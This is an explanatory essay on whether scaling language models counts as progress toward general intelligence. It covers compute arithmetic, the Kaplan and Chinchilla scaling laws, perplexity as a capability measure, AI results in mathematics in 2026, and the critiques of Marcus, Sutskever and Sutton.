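# Whether Scaling AI Models Is Progress Toward General Intelligence When Huge Models Answer Trivial Questions

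## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Scaling an AI model means improving it by adding parameters, training data or computing power while keeping the basic method the same. Much of the progress in language models since about 2019 has come this way, and some researchers expect further scaling to lead to general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Critics reply that scaling adds resources, which are different from intelligence, and that the difference shows when very large models deal with very easy questions.

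In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models a trivial question, "What is 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba had trained to write out its reasoning before answering, reached 5 within 39 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Its full response was 901 tokens long and contained 13 solutions, all of which gave 5. It broke the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the answer. On average, models trained to reason this way used about twenty times as many tokens on the question as conventional language models.

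### What a model spends on an answer

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The "32B" in QwQ's name means it has 32 billion of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable.

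Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one in two, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that is still used. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much calculation as the prediction. So training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations (training compute),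 and producing an answer of T tokens takes roughly 2NT (inference compute). QwQ used 901 tokens to add 2 and 3, which a pocket calculator does with one addition, and that comes to about 58 trillion operations. Stopping at the first correct answer would have taken 2.5 trillion.

The model uses billions of computations for every word, even in a simple sum, because it has no built-in adding routine to call on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using a method it had learned from text. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. In a standard design, every parameter takes part in every token, so the "5" at the end of a sum takes about as much computation as the decisive line of a proof. Some models use only part of their parameters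 for each token (a mixture of experts), which reduces the computation per token without tying it closely to difficulty.

The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model afterwards. The inference bill grows with every question. Setting 2NT equal to 6ND gives T = 3D, so a model of any size has used as much compute on answering as on training once it has handled three times as many tokens as it learned from. Suppose it learned from 10 trillion tokens. At 901 tokens an answer, the balance tips after about 33 billion answers, which a service with a billion such questions a day would reach in about a month. (The rule ignores the extra cost of long texts and of later rounds of training.)

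### "Scale is all you need"

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow together. This greatly encouraged people already inclined to believe in scale. The slogan "scale is all you need" followed, echoing *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The Inside View used the slogan in the title of its interview with a Montreal master's student who worked on scaling laws, *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, and it was eventually printed on T-shirts.

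In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the idea, called it "scaling-über-alles", though he notes that it became generally known as scaling maximalism. Marcus (2025) quotes more of the remark in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. De Freitas wanted models "bigger, safer, compute efficient", so even this very confident statement of the view included efficiency as a goal.

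The meaning of "scale" has also broadened since 2022, when it meant more parameters, data and training compute. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, treats that approach as dominant from 2019 to 2024 and describes a second one that developed alongside it, in which models use more inference compute by reasoning at length. Is the second approach still scaling, or is it a new idea? Marcus calls it a new thing to try to scale, and takes the industry's shift to it as a sign that the first approach no longer brought the returns it once had. QwQ's 13 solutions come from the second approach.

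### The argument in premises

The critics' case, laid out in steps, runs as follows.

1. Progress toward general intelligence means more intelligence, not more resources.
2. Scaling adds resources.
3. Scaled models spend heavily even on trivial queries, questions that a much smaller model or an ordinary program would answer equally well.
4. An intelligent system fits its effort to the difficulty of the task.
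5. So scaling is not progress toward general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premises 3 and 4 imply that scaled models fall short of intelligence in one respect, but a system can fall short of a goal while getting closer to it. Premises 1 and 2 imply only that adding resources is not in itself progress. Added resources may still lead to progress, as when a school doubles its teaching hours and its pupils learn more. The critics therefore need a further premise, that the added resources do not produce intelligence. Marcus has offered such a premise, that the measures improving with scale, above all success at predicting words, do not capture comprehension.

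Nobody disputes premise 2. Premise 1 is nearly a truism until someone defines intelligence. Resources that raise a system's ability also raise its intelligence if intelligence means what the system can do, but they may not if it means ability relative to the resources used.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the evidence on it is mixed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at different settings of the "effort" control, which lets users choose how much a model reasons. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Effort behaved more like a multiplier on spending than a limit that easy tasks never reach. But the tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and software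 work, which were easy for the models but not trivial, and the experimenters had turned the effort up themselves.

Other measurements suggest that reasoning models do adjust how much they write to a problem's difficulty. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment by the neuroscientists Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, who gave people and models the same seven types of problem. The longer a problem took people, the more tokens the models wrote, and arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared harder and easier sums, such as three numbers against two, in two open models from OpenAI. The harder kind drew more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the larger model matched the human pattern more closely. Hu and Wang suggest that the long reasoning other researchers had recorded for "2 + 2" reflects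 a floor, a minimum length that the model writes however simple the sum.

These results are compatible, because a model can use fewer tokens on sums than on puzzles and still use far more than the sums need. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ averaged 742 tokens on elementary-school word problems and 2,408 on competition problems. On the school problems, its first solution was usually right and took up less than 40% of the response.

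Premise 3 also conflates a model's size with the length of its answers. On the same school problems, Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model with more than twice QwQ's parameters, averaged 166 tokens per answer. By the rule of thumb above, the larger model used about 23 trillion operations per answer, roughly half of QwQ's 47 trillion. Its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with QwQ's 96.9%. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, found that the stronger models wrote less reasoning overall and concentrated it on the hard tasks, while the weaker ones reasoned almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. Ten models are not many, and a stronger model need not be a larger one. Still, if the pattern holds, excessive reasoning on easy tasks looks more like a weakness that fades as models improve than a consequence of their improvement.

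Premise 4 sounds like common sense, but it needs to specify what "effort" means. Chen and colleagues make a similar claim, that reasoning includes choosing a level of complexity to suit the problem, and *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that an agent should judge a task's difficulty before it starts to reason. If effort means energy, the human brain fits the premise poorly. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than the brain uses at rest. By that measure, a person adding 2 and 3 also runs a very large system for a trivial result. People do, however, adapt how much time they spend to the task.

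Difficulty may not be the right basis for deciding how much effort to spend. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people's and models' attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts tended to be longer than their successful ones. One explanation Wang considers is that a rational thinker continues for as long as further thought seems likely to be worth the effort, and so gives up early on a hopeless problem, however hard it is. Difficulty is also not always clear at the start. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably pick the right effort from a task's description. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check showed the answer to be wrong worked better.

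### Two questions and four kinds of efficiency

The argument combines two separate questions: whether scaling brings AI closer to general intelligence, and whether using so much computation on easy questions is justified. Suppose Alibaba had put a short program in front of QwQ that detected sums and sent them to a calculator. QwQ would no longer have wasted computation on 2 plus 3, but its performance on hard problems would have been the same. Developers already use similar methods. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on how complex the request is. A critic can fairly answer that such a program leaves the fault in place, since the large model still can't tell an easy question from a hard one. This is a better objection than the wasted computation, but it concerns a particular missing skill, which further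 training might supply. Efficiency alone is also weak evidence of general intelligence, since a calculator does sums very efficiently but has no general intelligence.

"Efficient" is the other word that causes trouble here. It can refer to any of four things:

- training compute: how much calculation it takes to build a model of a given ability;
- data or experience: how few examples a system needs in order to learn something, also known as sample efficiency;
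- compute per answer: how much calculation each response takes;
- actions: how few moves a system needs to master an unfamiliar environment.

Improving one kind of efficiency often worsens another. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens of training text, so the models that learned most from each token also cost the most to run per token. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on more text than would minimize the cost of training, because a smaller model costs less each time it answers.

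The number of actions a system takes is another separate measure. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and combines them into one count, the number of moves needed to solve a new environment on first contact. The count leaves out reasoning steps, so it misses the compute they use. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

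The complaint about 2 plus 3 concerns the compute used per answer. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper behind the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. QwQ's 901 tokens don't measure that efficiency, because they don't show how many examples the model needed to learn to add.

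## The view that scaling is progress

People who hold this view argue mostly from history. Methods that could use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that relied on human insight, so a researcher who wants more intelligent systems should look for ways to use more computation. The best-known version of this argument is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what succeeds).

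### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton (2019) observes in *The Bitter Lesson* that most AI research has proceeded as if the available computation would stay constant. If it did, building in human experts' knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

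The essay's first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching deeply through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture the human understanding of the game and were dismayed. They said that brute force might have won this time, but that it was not a general strategy and not how people play. Search was also central to the programs that succeeded at Go 20 years later, which also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

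In speech recognition, methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Early computer vision looked for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks use only a few general assumptions about images. Sutton sees the same pattern in both fields as in chess and Go. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but it later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up computation through search and learning.

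The complaint about using a huge model to add 2 and 3 resembles the defeated chess researchers' complaint. The chess program examined huge numbers of positions, which is wasteful by the standard of a grandmaster, who considers few, but it still won. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that large models work in an extravagant and unhuman way, but deny that we can learn much from this about where the method leads.

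This history is limited as evidence because Sutton chose the examples for their prominence, and each had a clear definition of success. The 1997 program could only play chess, so its victory shows which method won at chess but not whether winning brought general intelligence any closer. Sutton also ends the essay by wishing for systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A language model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, so it is an awkward example of his lesson.

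### The scaling laws

The essay recommended a direction but didn't estimate how much progress a given amount of computation would bring. Kaplan and colleagues published measurements less than a year later. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. They then measured each model's loss on text they had not used for training.

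The results followed power laws, which means that increasing a resource by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. When nothing else held the model back, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076 for parameters, D^−0.095 for training tokens and C^−0.050 for well-allocated compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. Surprisingly, changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. This fits Sutton's lesson well, since the designers' choices about shape mattered much less than the amount of parameters, data and compute.

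Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years, building models of up to 530 billion parameters and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that the advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one method, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes within it and plotted the loss against size. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. Across budgets, parameters and text needed to grow at about the same rate,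 so a model trained with ten times the compute should have roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

Part of the error came from how Kaplan's team scheduled its training runs. A training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as it nears the planned end of a run. The team used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the small final adjustments. Those losses were higher than they would have been in a shorter run planned to end at that point, which distorted the estimate of how much text a model needs.

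Hoffmann and colleagues then fitted a single formula to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is entirely predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
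- B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training.
- A, B, α and β, like E, are constants that researchers fit to the experiments.

The constants vary with the text. For C4, a public collection of web pages, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit of E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and α = β ≈ 0.353. The best model for a given compute budget has the N and D that minimize L while 6ND, the approximate training compute, stays fixed.

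The famous test of the formula compared two DeepMind models, Gopher, which followed the old advice, and Chinchilla, which followed the new. Training each took about the same amount of compute, close to 6 × 10^23 operations. DeepMind didn't train either model on C4 alone, so the losses below, calculated with the C4 constants, only illustrate how the terms trade off.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
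| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| Total loss, including E | 2.05 | 2.02 |

Gopher was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla outperformed it across a wide range of tasks and needed only a quarter of the computation to generate each token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

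Chinchilla supports both sides of this debate. A law fitted to small models correctly predicted the better design for a much larger one, which is strong evidence for trusting scaling laws. But the improvement came from using the same compute more efficiently, and the resulting model was smaller than the one it outperformed, so even in 2022 "scale" could not simply mean model size.

Extending the curves also requires caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate as it is extrapolated to larger training runs. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why loss follows a power law. Without an explanation, the only reason to expect the trend to continue is that it has continued so far.

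Even if the trend holds, the formula doesn't show how much the improvement matters. If Chinchilla's model and training text, as listed in the table, were both made ten times larger, training would take a hundred times the compute and the loss would fall from 2.02 to 1.94. That gain might be trivial or enormous, depending on what a model can do at 1.94 that it couldn't do at 2.02.

### From predicting text to doing things

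One reason to expect general ability from predicting text is that, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their opening lines, people can express and evaluate the vast majority of reasoning tasks in language. A legal question, a computer program and a proof are all text, and a system that continues each correctly has done the task.

A model can lower its loss for a while by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases. After that, much of the avoidable loss comes from tokens that depend on something harder to learn, such as the next move in a chess record or the last line of a calculation. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist can read a boiling point off a thermometer and write it down, but a model that predicts the number has to infer it from whatever else it knows about the substance.

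Researchers often put the same idea in terms of compression. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the shortest possible code for a message uses −log2 p bits for an item of probability p, which is a token's loss in different units. A better predictor therefore compresses text into a smaller file, which requires finding regularities in the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) claims a linear relationship between compression and intelligence.

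Some early evidence supported the expectation. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users liked, and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. The loss was higher on books and Wikipedia by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on the Reddit-selected pages as the models improved, so what the models learned wasn't specific to those pages.

That is generality across kinds of text, though, which is a weaker claim than generality across kinds of task. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that depend on a difficult inference may be a small share of them. A model could lower its average loss without getting better at predicting those tokens, or get much better at predicting them with hardly any effect on the average. The argument from prediction makes broad ability plausible, but only the models' performance can show whether they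 have it.

### The record to late 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems make a good test because no solution exists for a model to memorize and a computer can check a finished proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026, and calls the leading systems superhuman at finding such solutions. A few years earlier, people mocked such models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. As late as mid-2025, the headline news was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

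The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. Skeptics could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

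Most of the wave came from less celebrated work. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined them within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. The average result took about three hours of the computation behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten.

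Leech and colleagues classed only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%, as counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim. They classed most of the rest as general proofs. The release therefore doesn't support the explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying enough cases.

Past forecasts of AI progress are another kind of evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though their six-month predictions would have held up well if read as six to 18 months.

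Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. He had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to settle an open question on the level of the Millennium problems (seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize). Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

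This record seriously weakens a premise that Marcus's side needs, that the measures improving with scale don't capture comprehension. A proof that a computer has checked line by line isn't a score for predicting words. Other doubts remain. Mathematics is unusual because correct answers can be recognized with certainty, so progress there may be faster than in work whose results are harder to check. Todd notes that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

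### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

The systems improved a great deal, but crediting scale for the improvement requires a way to separate what pretraining contributed from what came later. OpenAI published figures that help with this in November 2026, while proposing a safety rule.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) states the scaling view about as strongly as anyone has since "The Game is Over". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He proposes that AI companies track that process with a shared measure, perplexity. The companies could each adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models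 reached a set milestone.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. It equals the geometric mean of 1/p1 to 1/pn, where p1 to pn are the probabilities the model gives to the n tokens that actually come next. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's main figures, which it gives as the logarithm of perplexity, in other words as loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. In terms of options, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1, with the next stage at about 2.0. The test text is OpenAI's own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity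 messen* (2026) reports, so nobody should set these losses beside the ones for web pages above.

On these figures, a small change in loss can mean a large change in ability. The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems is about 0.23. The scaling laws forecast the loss, but people learned which abilities came with it only once they had the model. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reproduces Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

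Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, who led the 2020 study that made loss famous. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own curve. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He adds that a limit based on loss would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) compares two models from Kaplan's data. GPT-4o, a conventional model, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have the same loss of about 0.904, but they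 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

The objection that loss is not ability is correct, at least as a point about measurement, because two models can predict text equally well and differ greatly in what they can do. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI concedes in its own post that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity, even though models solve hard problems this way.

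Comparing scores between companies is even harder, because perplexity depends on how a system splits text into tokens. Lambert points out this weakness in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. Suppose a model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Its perplexity on that word is 2. If another system treats the whole word as one token and gives it the same overall probability, one quarter, its perplexity is 4, although both predicted the word equally well.

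None of this refutes Pachocki's claim about where the intelligence comes from. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so o1's extra ability could come from making better use of what the model learned in pretraining. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is also consistent with the later training having created something new.

### How much of the credit belongs to scale

Pretraining seems to have contributed little to OpenAI's progress for nearly three years. In Zvi's reading of the company's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, so the gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes it as another tenfold increase in pretraining and says that OpenAI then quietly retired it. The apparent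 lack of progress in pretraining may be partly a measurement artifact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years and admits that its test set is small.

At the time, many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that more pretraining would no longer bring much improvement. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that neither GPT-4.5 nor xAI's Grok 3, the largest pretraining runs then known, seemed much better qualitatively than models trained with far less compute. It added, in a qualification that now looks more important, that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects and had probably not had effective reinforcement learning, which is inconvenient on a model that large.

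Pretraining then began to improve again. Zvi dates the change to GPT-5.3 and sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The breakthroughs in mathematics came during this second phase, at a loss well below GPT-4's. This period favors the scaling view more than the preceding years did. However, reinforcement learning and long reasoning were also improving, and no published comparison holds them fixed while the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76.

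Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the split for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It compares reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capability rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half the progress happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, and it would be rash to apply it to the mathematics.

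Scale doesn't account for all of the other half, either. A lower loss can come from more compute or from better use of the same compute, as Chinchilla showed. For this reason, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure. In remarks that Zvi quotes, the researcher says that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which sounds like new ideas at least as much as larger data centers.

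Sutton's version of the view accounts for all this more easily than the slogan does. His two methods were search and learning. A model that tries several lines of reasoning before answering is doing something like search, and reinforcement learning is how the Go systems learned when they played against themselves. Todd likewise counts four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute used when answering, and the software that lets models work as agents) and finds that all four have kept working. Scaling deserves credit for most of the record if it means finding methods that improve with computation and then supplying the computation, but a good deal less if it means adding parameters, data and compute to an unchanged method, because somebody first had to work out how to train a model to reason.

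## The view that scale is not general intelligence

Most critics of scaling accept that the models have improved enormously, but doubt that more parameters, data and compute will supply what is still missing. They disagree about what that is, and their arguments are best considered separately because a result that refutes one may not affect another.

### Marcus and models of the world

Gary Marcus has been making this case since March 2022, when he published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He argued that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the decades-long improvement in computer chips, arguably had. Marcus recalls that almost all of the field's elite fought back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance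 weren't hitting walls either, though he later became a well-known doubter of language models himself.

Marcus thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which a system can consult and correct. He wants at least part of it to be symbolic, using explicit terms a program can manipulate, like the named quantities in a spreadsheet. Without one, in his view, a model can write fluently about things that never happened. In February 2025 he tried Grok 3, which xAI had built with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. It confidently described a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had not occurred, and it couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle.

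Examples like these soon go out of date. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to an earlier round of the argument, points out that new versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in the old ones. Marcus granted that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

The two sides accept the same examples but disagree about whether the errors are separate gaps or symptoms of a single fault. If they are separate gaps, training can fill them one by one. If they share a single fault, people should keep finding new errors of the same kind however many the developers fix. Marcus's collection isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because a handful of striking failures shows that models fail but not how often.

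Marcus also noted in 2025 that everybody who built reasoning models demonstrated them on mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data. He thought the method was unlikely to work as well in the open-ended real world. He was right about where the models would be strongest, but his "pure fantasy" remark about mathematics shows that he badly underestimated their strength there. At the end of that year, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he still regarded language models as useful groundwork for general intelligence but thought they would probably never deliver the promised revolution themselves.

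### What the scaling laws leave out

Another argument is that the scaling laws, even if correct, don't show that larger models will keep gaining new abilities. The laws predict loss, not abilities, and the new abilities gained through scaling so far don't guarantee more.

Scaling might also stop adding abilities if a model can do only the tasks that its training text contains in some form. More text would then help until there were no new tasks left to add. After that, the loss could keep falling with little improvement in what the model can do.

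Other trends have ended without much warning. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, when manufacturers decided that more speed was no longer worth the cost, and nobody could have predicted either date from the trendline. Training text may also run short. In 2024 YouTube held about 150 billion minutes of video, but so much of it is music, game footage or near silence that a full transcript would probably contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train its Llama 3 models.

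This argument now looks about half right. There is still no law connecting loss to abilities. But the supposition about tasks has held up poorly, because nobody's training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if it contained many of the techniques. The lack of a law also means that nobody can tell from the loss curves that abilities are about to stop improving.

### Sutskever on generalization

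Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist while it built the early GPT models, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he describes the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a return to an age of research. He says a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so what they learn on one task carries over poorly to the next.

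Sutskever's everyday example is a coding assistant. A user points out a bug, and the model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second. When the user points out the second, the model apologizes again and brings back the first. Yet such a model can score very well on hard tests. Sutskever suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with inspiration from the tests they want the model to do well on. If the skills it learns then carry over poorly to other tasks, it will have excellent scores but disappoint people in ordinary use.

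Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. When he asks Patel which student would have the better career, Patel picks the second, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

The comparison is persuasive, but supporters of scaling have a reply. A developer can give a model 10,000 hours of practice in every subject that has exercises, which no student could fit into a lifetime, and a system that has practiced almost everything doesn't need to generalize very far. Poor generalization would then matter most in work for which nobody can set exercises, because the work is new or because nobody can mark the answers.

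Sutskever still thinks the best system will need a great deal of compute. He also thinks machines can learn as well as people do, since people are proof that such learning is possible. He says he has ideas about how to achieve this but declines to share them.

### Sutton on learning from experience

The scaling view takes its history from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton considers language models the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton says that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen if it does something and can check its prediction against what happens. He adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because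 it changes nothing in the world.

Patel objected that reinforcement learning does give language models goals, such as solving mathematics problems, and that the models then achieve them. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of a step in a proof from the rules, but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. This distinction keeps the most impressive results of 2026 from counting against his view, although he drew it before they happened.

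Sutton also complains that language models stop learning once people start to use them. Their weights (the parameters that connect a network's units) "never change," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and the co-founder of his new company. Sutton thinks no amount of preparation can replace learning on the job, because the world is vastly bigger than any mind in it. A new employee, for example, has to find out what a particular client likes and how a particular colleague works. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

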